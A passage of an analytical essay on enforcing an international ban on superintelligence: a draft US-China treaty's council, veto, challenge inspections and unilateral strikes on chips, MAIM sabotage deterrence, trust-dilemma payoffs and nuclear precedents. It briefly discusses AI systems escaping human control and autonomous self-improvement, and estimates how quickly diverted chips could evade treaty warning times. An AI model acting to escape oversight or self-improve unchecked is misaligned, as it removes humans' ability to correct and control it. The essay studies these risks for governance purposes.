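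Under the draft treaty, an Executive Council would set policy and approve special inspections, and a technical body would coordinate monitoring. The Council would appoint the technical body's Director-General. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and could add others later. Both countries would have to agree to any positive decision, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency the Director-General could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

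Scher and colleagues also sketch six stages that lead up to the treaty and continue after it. Secure communication channels come in the second stage, and negotiations on a ban begin in the third. By that scheme, Washington and Beijing have taken some of the early steps but none that require major sacrifices.

### From suspicion to punishment

A government that suspects another of cheating would follow this procedure:

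1. It notifies the accused government, the Director-General and the Executive Council. The accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days.
2. If the answer does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Council for a challenge inspection of a suspected site. Every Council member must approve.
3. The accused must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's call. Both the accuser and the accused must accept the inspectors, and no country has to admit more than twenty such inspections a year.
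4. If the Council finds a breach, it can impose extra monitoring, require the offender to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the treaty calls Protective Actions.

Protective Actions include sabotage by cyberattack, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A government would normally have to try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first, but it could skip these in an emergency. Any party could act alone, without the Executive Council's permission, if it had "credible evidence" of a serious breach and the action was necessary and proportionate. It would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had gone. The other parties would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action afterwards.

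Baruch's proposal required proof of intent for "wilful interference" and waived the veto only for destructive uses of atomic energy. To close both gaps, Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would presume that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so a violator could not avoid punishment by claiming a harmless purpose.

Baruch's list also left a state free to withdraw first and build a bomb afterwards. Under the 2025 draft, a withdrawing state must give twelve months' notice. In that time it must destroy its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or place them under Council-approved control. Other governments could still take Protective Actions against it after it left.

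The legal basis for striking first is weaker. Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter and argue that self-defence against superintelligence may require pre-emptive action. Baruch's delegation made a similar argument in July 1946, and Gromyko's objection still holds, because Article 51 refers to an attack that "occurs". Article 103 is a bigger obstacle here than it was to the veto waiver, because the Charter obliges states to refrain from force, and that obligation prevails over the AI treaty. A state that had signed the AI treaty might have a poor case against a narrow strike it had agreed to in advance, but the treaty would also expose states that never joined to the same strikes without their consent.

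### Reasons for keeping the veto

Baruch wanted the permanent members of the Security Council to give up a veto they already had, whereas Scher and colleagues would give two of them, the United States and China, an additional one. Their main reason is that no AI agreement is viable without both countries, and that powerful states will join only if it suits their security and economic interests. The sponsors of the UN Charter used much the same argument in 1945 to explain the Security Council veto to the smaller states.

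They also want a treaty that can change quickly, because AI develops faster than diplomats usually work. Two governments can agree on an amendment sooner than a hundred can. The veto would matter less for detection, because the United States and China would each run their own verification effort, and the technical body would have to give both of them everything it learned. Neither would need the Council's help to assess the facts.

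The best argument for the veto is that it would keep the ban in force when the members disagree. In the Security Council, disagreement usually means that nobody punishes the violator. In the Executive Council, it would also leave the ceiling in place, because both members would have to agree to raise it. Scher and colleagues count on this to protect the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. A government tired of the restrictions could not lift them alone, and its rival's inspectors could refuse any large training run it proposed.

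So the rule works well for deciding what is allowed, but the same rule would decide whether somebody has broken the treaty.

### When the accused sits on the Executive Council

The procedure could work well if a state outside the Executive Council cheated and neither the United States nor China wanted to protect it. Russia, Britain and France would have no vote unless they had joined the Council, so the United States and China could order an inspection and call for sanctions within days. But either could block the inspection of a friend, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can shield one.

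Suppose instead that American intelligence finds signs of 10,000 undeclared chips in a Chinese industrial park. The United States complains, and five days later China answers that the building is an aluminium smelter. The United States asks for a challenge inspection, but China votes against it, so no inspection takes place. China can block a finding of violation and a call for sanctions in the same way. The United States could block all the same steps if China suspected undeclared chips in Nevada.

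A Baruch-style waiver of the veto would not solve the problem in a Council of two, because if the accused lost its vote, the accuser would be the only judge. In the Security Council, a waiver would at least have left the decision to several other governments.

The United States could still act alone, since Protective Actions do not require the Council's consent. China would have promised not to retaliate, but if it had already broken the treaty's central promise, it might well break that one too. The United States could also veto any finding that its action had been excessive. Each member could therefore break the treaty, or punish the other for an imagined breach, without the Council ruling against it. This is close to Acheson's view that enforcement depends on what governments are willing to do. The commentary on the draft concedes that no agreement can stop a government from doing what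 it considers necessary for its security.

But other governments would have no independent finding. If the United States bombed a building in China based on its own intelligence, Brazil or India would have to decide whether to believe the American claim. The Director-General might help them, because the draft allows him to publish detailed information from the technical body's reviews of AI models if he judges that this may be needed to reduce the risk of human extinction. The accused country could not dismiss him alone, since a recall needs both members, but it could refuse to reappoint him when his four-year term ended. He would also have little to publish about a site his staff had never entered.

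The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule. Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the convention's but reversed its voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's Executive Council votes within twelve hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. In an AI council of two, nobody could vote, so every inspection would go ahead up to the yearly limit. Governments might still find this hard to accept, since an accuser could use inspections to look inside military data centres. The rule has never had a real test, because no country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century.

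The veto does less harm at declared sites, where inspectors would already be present and would need no vote to stay. A government that wanted to use the chips there illegally would have to deceive the inspectors or expel them. Expelling them would send the same kind of signal as the Pooh-Bah's soldiers did in the consultants' 1946 story.

### How long a warning would last

The value of that signal depends on how quickly a violator could finish a training run. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a standard numerical precision, but chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 40 per cent of their maximum, 10,000 of them perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. They would reach 10²⁴ operations, the treaty's ceiling for new models, in 250,000 seconds, or just under three days.

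| Diverted chips | Time to 10²³ operations (ceiling for older models) | Time to 10²⁴ operations (ceiling for new models) | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues calculate that 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in 1.2 days. They assume 50 per cent utilisation of the chips and a lower numerical precision, which roughly doubles the speed. On the same assumptions, 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

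Crossing the treaty's ceiling would be illegal but not necessarily dangerous, since companies had trained dozens of models above it by mid-2025 without catastrophe. The last column, 10²⁶ operations, is probably closer to what other governments would worry about. That figure is a hundred times the ceiling. It does not appear in the draft treaty, but President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it as a threshold for reporting training runs to the government. Nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, so the column only illustrates how the times grow.

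The table also assumes that the chips work together as one machine without breaking down, that the violator has its staff, data and software ready, and that the first attempt succeeds. Any failure would lengthen the times. The warning would be shorter than the table suggests if other governments noticed the run late, or if the violator had newer chips or improved an existing model instead of training a new one. Better methods could shorten it most. If the computation needed for a given level of ability kept falling by a factor of three each year, after two years 10,000 chips could match the result of the 290-day run in about 32 days.

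In 1946 the Board of Consultants expected about a year between the seizure of a plant and a significant threat. On these assumptions, a violator with 10,000 chips would give a similar length of warning. With 100,000 chips it would give one month, well below the three months at the bottom of Baruch's private range. The warning is shorter mainly because a violator in 1946 would still have had to produce and assemble a bomb, whereas the owner of a completed data centre only has to run a different program. The comparison is rough, because a finished training run is not a weapon and the violator would still have to put the model to use.

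Scher and colleagues know that this is a weakness. They estimate that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments destroyed the existing chips and the factories that make them. Their draft keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI services, and it lets the Council cap chip production so that no country builds up a large reserve. The consultants of 1946 made a similar choice when they accepted working reactors around the world for the sake of atomic power.

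Secret chips might give no warning. The chips in a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would draw about seven megawatts, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site of that size, but they are unsure about one with 1,000 chips. They also believe smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so a government that wanted undeclared chips might not have to make them.

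Even the draft's fast procedure would use up much of a short warning period. The accused government has five days to explain and another day to open the site, so inspectors might enter on the sixth day if the Council approved the inspection immediately. By then, 10,000 chips would have done twice the computation that the treaty allows for a new model. In a 29-day run, the other governments would have 23 days left to inspect, argue and respond. The UN Security Council took five days to punish North Korea's first nuclear test, when no member wanted to block the punishment. The snapback procedure for Iran took 30 days, so it would have finished a day after the run.

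Baruch's argument for settling penalties in advance is therefore stronger for AI than it was for the bomb. If a violator needs a month to achieve its aim, governments that spend three weeks choosing between an embargo and a strike will have only about a week left to act.

### Penalties that take effect without a new decision

The simplest prearranged penalty is to stop selling chips to the violator. This is feasible because the supply chain depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes a machine needed to produce them. A country that imports all its chips would suffer badly.

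China is a harder target because it makes some AI chips itself, and the United States already restricts which chips it can buy. The United States looks even harder to punish because Nvidia is an American company. Nvidia relies on factories in Taiwan, so foreign governments could in principle cut off America's supply, but Taiwan depends on American arms and would be very unlikely to try.

Stopping sales is also slow. Chips remain useful for a few years, so an embargo would not stop a training run on chips the violator already had. Cutting off rented computing power works faster, because the owner of a data centre can lock out a foreign customer the same day. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Beijing objected. But such a rule affects only countries that rent computing power from abroad, and a government planning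 a serious breach would presumably use chips on its own territory.

Trade measures could hurt either country. The United States can withhold chips, and China can withhold critical minerals that American industry needs. Both governments already use these controls in their ordinary rivalry, under a truce that runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A penalty already in force cannot deter much. The United States might get more out of its chip controls by offering to lift them if China complied. It could then threaten to restore them, which would not require anyone else's permission.

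Majority voting would require a larger Executive Council. If it had nine members and the accused could not vote, the Council could order inspections and declare a violation, as the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did over Syria despite Russian opposition. It would be much less able to impose a penalty on the United States or China, because the members would still have to carry it out. Majority voting is therefore more useful for findings than for penalties, and it might be easier to accept if it were limited to findings. Even then, both countries would have to submit to the judgement of governments they could not control, which Scher and colleagues designed their Council to avoid.

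A snapback rule would avoid the vote by listing penalties in the treaty that begin when the technical body reports that a government has expelled its inspectors, unless every Council member agrees to stop them. The accused could not block the penalties alone, provided it also gave up its veto over the report that starts them. The draft's emergency thresholds work the opposite way, since a single member could end them by withholding its consent. Even with snapback, a superpower accused of cheating on AI would probably deny that the penalties had taken effect, as Russia and China denied that the sanctions on Iran had returned. The rule would mainly help by giving other governments a legal duty to act before that dispute was settled.

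Hardware could make a penalty more automatic than that. In their notes on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues suggest building locks into new chips so that the chips run only while several governments keep approving their licences. As with snapback, one government could trigger the penalty, because the chips would stop if it withheld approval. They also suggest kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's data centres. Acheson's point about automatic sanctions still applies to the locks, since a government would have to withhold approval, but the penalty would not depend on customs officers or soldiers obeying orders.

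Locks on the chips would work even if the accused state sat on the Council, because its vote would not matter. They might fail if the accused state made the chips, since it could produce some without locks, though inspectors at the factories would make that harder to hide. It is also doubtful that the locks would hold. The draft's commentary accepts an estimate of two to five years to develop secure mechanisms, but that estimate assumes a state that cheats in secret and fears getting caught. A government that openly defied the treaty could take its own chips apart without that fear.

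Governments would also worry that a rival could abuse a kill switch in a quarrel over Taiwan or tariffs, since it would give the rival power over hospitals, banks and armed forces that depend on AI. The draft allows for remote controls that the Executive Council could use to disable chips when nobody can verify compliance. But both members would have to agree, so neither could use these controls against the other.

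A last suggestion is to put the most important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner left the treaty. The owner's vote and chip factories would then matter less than the location of the machines. But the host would have to be willing to confiscate or destroy a superpower's property. The United States and China would also have to move nearly all their large clusters abroad, because they could use any left at home to break the treaty. Neither government is likely to give another country that much power over its economy.

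### The appetite for an agency

All these designs assume that governments want an international body with real authority over AI. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, doubts that they do. A law professor in Singapore, he had himself argued for an international AI agency in 2021 and later worked as principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI. He sees "no appetite" for anything remotely as elaborate as the International Atomic Energy Agency. The UN Secretary-General welcomed the idea of an AI agency in 2023, but the Global Digital Compact that member states adopted in 2024 does not mention one. The member states asked only for a proposal for an office to coordinate the UN's existing work.

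Chesterman also thinks the comparison with atomic energy fails, because atomic energy depends on a well-defined set of techniques and specific materials, while AI has countless uses and is hard to contain. Scher and colleagues have a partial answer, which holds only while training stays expensive. Large-scale training currently needs thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count.

He also objects that private companies, not governments, build most of the important models. By 2022, industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University was tracking. The UN is often badly suited to dealing with companies directly, and often opposed to it. The draft treaty leaves each government to control the companies on its own territory, so the UN would not have to. But a company might train an illegal model without its government's knowledge, and the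 accused government would then have to choose between punishing an important company and protecting it with a veto.

Chesterman was writing about a UN agency with many members, and a council of two governments would not need the support of the whole UN. In some ways, though, the council would require more of the great powers than the atomic agency does. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. The AI treaty would put Chinese inspectors in American data centres and let them refuse permission for a training run, and American inspectors would have the same power in China. Trump's rejection of "globalist regulation" suggests that his government would not accept this. Scher and colleagues reply that leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger, but leaders would have to be frightened enough to trust a rival's inspectors.

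Chesterman also notes that Article 43 of the UN Charter commits members to negotiate agreements that would put national troops at the Security Council's disposal. The Military Staff Committee, which was to advise on using those troops, reported in 1948 that it could not complete its task. The committee still meets, but no government has concluded such an agreement in eight decades. The draft AI treaty does not provide for a common force, so any government that acted against a violator would have to use its own forces.

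## Enforcing limits on AI without a council: threats and self-interest

The draft treaty of 2025 would let a government strike a violator's chips without a vote, but a council would still set the limits and review the strike afterwards. Two other proposals need no council to punish violators. One relies on each government's fear that rivals would sabotage its bid for superintelligence, and the other on governments seeing that the race itself could destroy them. If either works, the veto is irrelevant because nobody has to vote for a punishment.

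### Sabotage as a deterrent

The first proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the great powers can already hold each other's AI projects hostage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Eric Schmidt formerly headed Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data.

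Hendrycks and colleagues consider a government whose rival is close to building superintelligence. The rival may be able to dominate every other country if it keeps control of the system, and the system may endanger everyone if it doesn't. The government can accept neither outcome, so it has good reason to sabotage the project first, through anything from a covert cyberattack to a strike on a data centre. Each side knows this about the other, so neither tries to build superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

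The reasoning resembles Admiral Leahy's in 1946, that only fear would make governments comply, but without the Security Council vote he wanted. It also differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A country whose missile submarines survive a surprise attack can still destroy the attacker, so it can afford to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as a formula. Suppose a nuclear first strike costs I to mount and has a probability π of destroying the enemy's arsenal. If it works, the attacker wins a prize worth V. If it fails, retaliation does damage D. The strike is worthwhile only if:

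V > [I + (1 − π)D] / π

With I at 1 and D at 100, an attacker needs a prize worth more than 102 if its chance of success is even, and more than 910 if its chance is one in ten. Striking first therefore makes less sense the better the arsenals can survive an attack.

The same paper argues that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable people at most mental tasks, has no such safeguard. It assumes that the winner would dominate the loser so completely that the loser could not retaliate, and that if the winner lost control of its system, the loser would be ruined too. On those assumptions, a threat of sabotage is useful only until the rival succeeds. Unlike a nuclear power, which can respond after an attack, a government relying on MAIM has to act within the warning time, which might be a month if the rival had 100,000 chips.

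### Visibility, damage and escalation

MAIM can work only if governments can see a dangerous project, stop it, and do so without starting a larger war. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, points out that the first two conditions rest on a key assumption. It is that there is some level of progress late enough for outsiders to recognise and early enough for them to interrupt, and that interrupting it would prevent superintelligence.

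It is hard to tell what a large data centre is being used for, even though the building is easy to see. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who was ahead. They might even go to war, each expecting to win.

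In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney reject the comparison with nuclear deterrence. They also question whether the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, since the two are probably only months apart. If neither can, they have little reason to risk a war by sabotaging each other. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that a lead could open quickly through "intelligence recursion", the term in *Superintelligence Strategy* for AI research done by AI systems without human involvement. It argues that a country that achieved this could greatly expand its research effort, so a gap of a few months might grow.

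That is a reasonable answer about the motive for sabotage, but it makes sabotage harder to time. If a lead opens only once research suddenly speeds up, rivals may get little warning before it becomes decisive. Gradual progress gives them longer to notice and respond, but less reason to attack. MAIM works best between these cases, when progress is fast enough to frighten a rival but slow enough for it to act.

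Sabotage also has to do enough damage. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would, and a government that feared them would presumably strengthen its defences. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if leading projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable. Secrecy also weakens sabotage as a deterrent, because a government that blames a technical fault for its project's failure learns nothing about its rival's resolve and will probably try again.

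To limit escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to understand in advance which responses would follow which provocations, and to build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill few people. They also favour inspections. But if the United States or China struck the other, it would still be attacking a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from "engaging in ostensibly harmless activity". They add that politicians are currently likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely but also makes the threat of sabotage less believable.

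They do not rule out an attack. The United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might do so again if a rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also suggests that an adversary could accept a risk of nuclear war to avoid a threat to its sovereignty. Wildeford and Delaney fear confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban crisis, partly because the rules would be far less clear. In 1962 Washington could show the world photographs of the missiles, but a photograph of a data centre would not reveal what the AI systems inside were doing.

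A government could also use deterrence to protect its own AI project. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of forty-three works, cites a 2022 suggestion by Seth Baum and colleagues that rival AI powers might coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. MAIM, by contrast, requires governments to expect no retaliation for such attacks when the cause is serious enough. If the United States convinced China that it would answer any strike on a data centre with a strike on Chinese territory, the threat would protect American hospitals and banks from sabotage, but it would also protect any secret American bid for superintelligence.

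Finally, a threat restrains a government only if that government expects to be safe when it complies. AI Frontiers argues that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. *Demonstrating Restraint* therefore considers more demanding ways for a leading state to reassure its rivals, including hardware that keeps AI systems from having certain capabilities. Without such measures, a rival might attack a country that had stopped well short of superintelligence, and the country would have gained nothing by stopping.

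### The trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that governments would need to be threatened much less if they understood their own position. They accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions behind the American case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They conclude from these same assumptions that racing is extremely dangerous, even for the country in front.

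A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack before the project was finished. If the leader avoided that war, it might still lose control of a system assumed to be capable of defeating the world's strongest armies. If it kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country. Katzke and Futerman say this could end the American democracy that the project was supposed to defend.

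Secrecy offers little help. If foreign spies can steal the work, rivals keep pace and the leader gains little, but if they can't, rivals may see force as their only option. A project this large would also be very hard to hide.

Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows what government A gets in each game, and the same values apply to B with the roles reversed. The numbers for the trust dilemma are theirs. The prisoner's dilemma differs only in the value of racing alone, which is 12 instead of 2.

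| Government A | Government B | A's payoff in the trust dilemma | A's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 10 | 10 |
| Races | Holds back | 2 | 12 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |

In both games, if B races, A does better by racing too, since it gets 1 instead of 0. The games differ when B holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma, A still does better by racing, getting 12 instead of 10, so it races whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both race and end up with 1. A treaty that only recorded their promises would fail, because each would gain by cheating.

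In the trust dilemma, a government whose rival holds back gets 10 by holding back and only 2 by racing, so mutual restraint is stable once both expect it. A race is also stable, because a government that expects its rival to race will race as well, so the danger is that governments will race out of suspicion rather than greed.

The payoffs determine how much trust a government needs. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is therefore better whenever p is more than one in nine, or about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman use similar reasoning to argue that inspections need not be perfect. They also think enforcement would probably be unnecessary if both governments were rational and had even limited trust in each other.

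They contrast this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote in 2023 that governments must "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". But they still rely partly on the threat of attack. They write that the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough", and they assign a low value to racing alone partly because a rival might attack. If Wildeford and Delaney are right that mutual sabotage probably won't work, that value should be higher than 2, and the case for self-enforcement is weaker.

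### A government that expects to win safely

The two governments are also most likely to disagree about the value of racing alone. A government that trusts its engineers, doubts that anyone would attack and expects to rule the world kindly will set that value well above 2. The next table raises this payoff and leaves the others in the trust dilemma unchanged.

| Value to A of racing alone | How likely A must think it that B will hold back |
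|---|---|
| 2 | More than 11% |
| 6 | More than 20% |
| 8 | More than 33% |
| 9 | More than 50% |
| 10 or more | No level of trust is enough |

Only one government has to hold this view. Suppose the United States values a solo win at 12 and China values it at 2. The United States races whatever China does. China would prefer mutual restraint, but it races too because it can see that the United States will. Both get 1 instead of the 10 they would get from mutual restraint. A treaty would have to make racing less attractive to Washington, which might take a penalty worth more than 2. That raises Acheson's question of who would impose the penalty on the United States.

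Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government races despite the danger. The United States is close to superintelligence and believes it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling it, which leaves a 10 per cent risk of disaster. It also believes that if it stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence instead. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than human extinction, so it takes the smaller risk and goes ahead.

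A treaty could change this decision without punishing anyone if inspections lowered the perceived chance of a Chinese project from 20 per cent to 5. But 5 per cent would no longer be low enough if American engineers became more confident and put the risk of losing control at 3 per cent. As a government grows more confident that it can control its own AI, it needs better verification before it will stop.

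Safety research can therefore increase the total risk. Hatz describes a 2022 model by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can do this by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. In the table, better safety methods raise the value of racing alone. They may well still be worth having, since they improve a race that would happen anyway.

The payoffs also go to leaders as much as to countries. Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power in a few hands as a drawback of winning, as most citizens would. A president or party secretary who expected to be one of those few might see it differently.

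Rendall and colleagues offer some evidence of what the two governments think. They quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that the United States will stay ahead of China, but they judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. A slogan is poor evidence of what a government would do when facing a real danger. Still, Trump uses this one to describe a prize for the winner without mentioning the possibility that everybody loses.

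The assumption of a decisive advantage could also be wrong. In the Perry World House essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If so, the country that came second would keep its deterrent, and governments would have less reason to race or to risk war by sabotaging a rival. But the danger of losing control of AI would remain, and a leader who no longer feared attack might think racing was safer.

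### Mutual vulnerability and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 2025, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, used nuclear history to consider when rivals might come to share the view of the race that Katzke and Futerman recommend. According to Hatz, they argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in keeping the bomb from other countries. Boudreaux and his colleagues think a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what "AI stability" would mean and see the benefits of collective restraint.

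The dates fit this explanation. Only the United States had the bomb in 1946, but by the time serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965, each side could devastate the other. Asterisk's *the puzzle of non proliferation* describes another change, which is that Washington and Moscow had become tacit partners who saw a wave of new nuclear powers approaching. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, had expected that eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973, among them Sweden, India, Australia and Germany. The superpowers might have wanted to prevent this even if one had been much stronger than the other.

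The treaty let the superpowers keep their own arsenals, so it is a better precedent for keeping superintelligence from third countries than for persuading the United States and China to give it up. The American and Soviet agreements of 1972, which limited the two countries' own missiles and missile defences, are closer to what an AI treaty would need. They also came after both countries had become vulnerable, which supports the RAND argument.

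If the argument is right, it is discouraging for attempts to limit AI. The superpowers became vulnerable to each other by building nuclear weapons, which they could do because the weapons stayed under their control. Two governments that each built superintelligence before agreeing to limit it might already have lost control of it. MAIM might avoid this problem, since two countries could be vulnerable to each other's sabotage before either had a superintelligent system, but both would have to know they were vulnerable. Soviet and American leaders had test explosions and missiles as evidence, while the effect of sabotage on an AI project is still disputed.

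AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) objects more broadly that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Hatz answers this kind of criticism by noting that a comparison can be useful because it shows what will not transfer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor model for AI, but its history is still a warning that a government may refuse an agreement as long as it expects the terms to make its rival's lead permanent.

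### What a treaty would still supply

Hendrycks and colleagues think a treaty without enforcement is toothless, while Katzke and Futerman think a sound treaty would hardly need enforcing. Yet both proposals depend on information that governments can't easily get on their own. Acheson and Lilienthal thought an atomic treaty could supply much the same information: agreed facts, a clear sign of a breach, and warning.

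Agreed facts would make sabotage by mistake less likely. Under MAIM, a government might attack an ordinary data centre that it misread as a bid for superintelligence, and inspectors who worked there could show that the centre was harmless. In the trust dilemma, the same inspectors would make each government more confident that the other was holding back. But they would also see more than whether a government was complying. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the country inspected.

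Katzke and Futerman think this is manageable for superintelligence, because it would need enormous data centres that look different from most civilian ones. Governments could also keep their largest training sites apart from the computers that run military AI. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread a training run over many sites or get the same result with far less computation.

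A shared definition of breach is harder to write. *Superintelligence Strategy* identifies the dangerous step as fully autonomous AI research, as opposed to research in which AI assists people. But companies already rely heavily on AI agents to write code, and Rendall and colleagues think this is arguably an early stage of AI improving itself. There may be no clear point at which AI stops assisting and becomes autonomous. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines would work. They found that the more precisely someone defines a threshold, for example as a score on a particular test, the less well it captures the intended danger.

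A treaty can still use an imperfect line, because other governments can learn more from a breach of an agreed line than from a breach of a private one. Even if a training run just above the draft treaty's ceiling did no harm, the government responsible would have to explain why it broke its promise when it could easily have asked for an exception. One interviewee called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". An agreed line would also help with the doubt that Rendall and colleagues raise about MAIM, because governments would be responding to a broken promise rather than threatening war over ostensibly harmless activity. Their allies and voters might find that easier to accept.

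A government that relies on sabotage needs warning, since it has to act before the rival succeeds. Warning also helps in the trust dilemma, even if nobody is punished. A government that holds back while its rival cheats gets 0, largely because it finds out too late. Suppose inspections let it find out soon enough to catch up partway, so that it gets 0.5 instead. If it values racing alone at 9, it now needs to see at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will hold back before it does so itself, down from one in two without inspections.

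This is a better defence of Lilienthal's warning device than he had in 1946. A warning may keep a nervous government from breaking the treaty, because it no longer has to race in case its rival is cheating. It won't stop a government that values racing alone at 12, which would race even if it were certain that its rival was holding back. Such a government might change its mind if shown that its confidence was mistaken. If it didn't, other governments would have to threaten it with sabotage or something worse, and be ready to carry out the threat against a country with nuclear weapons.
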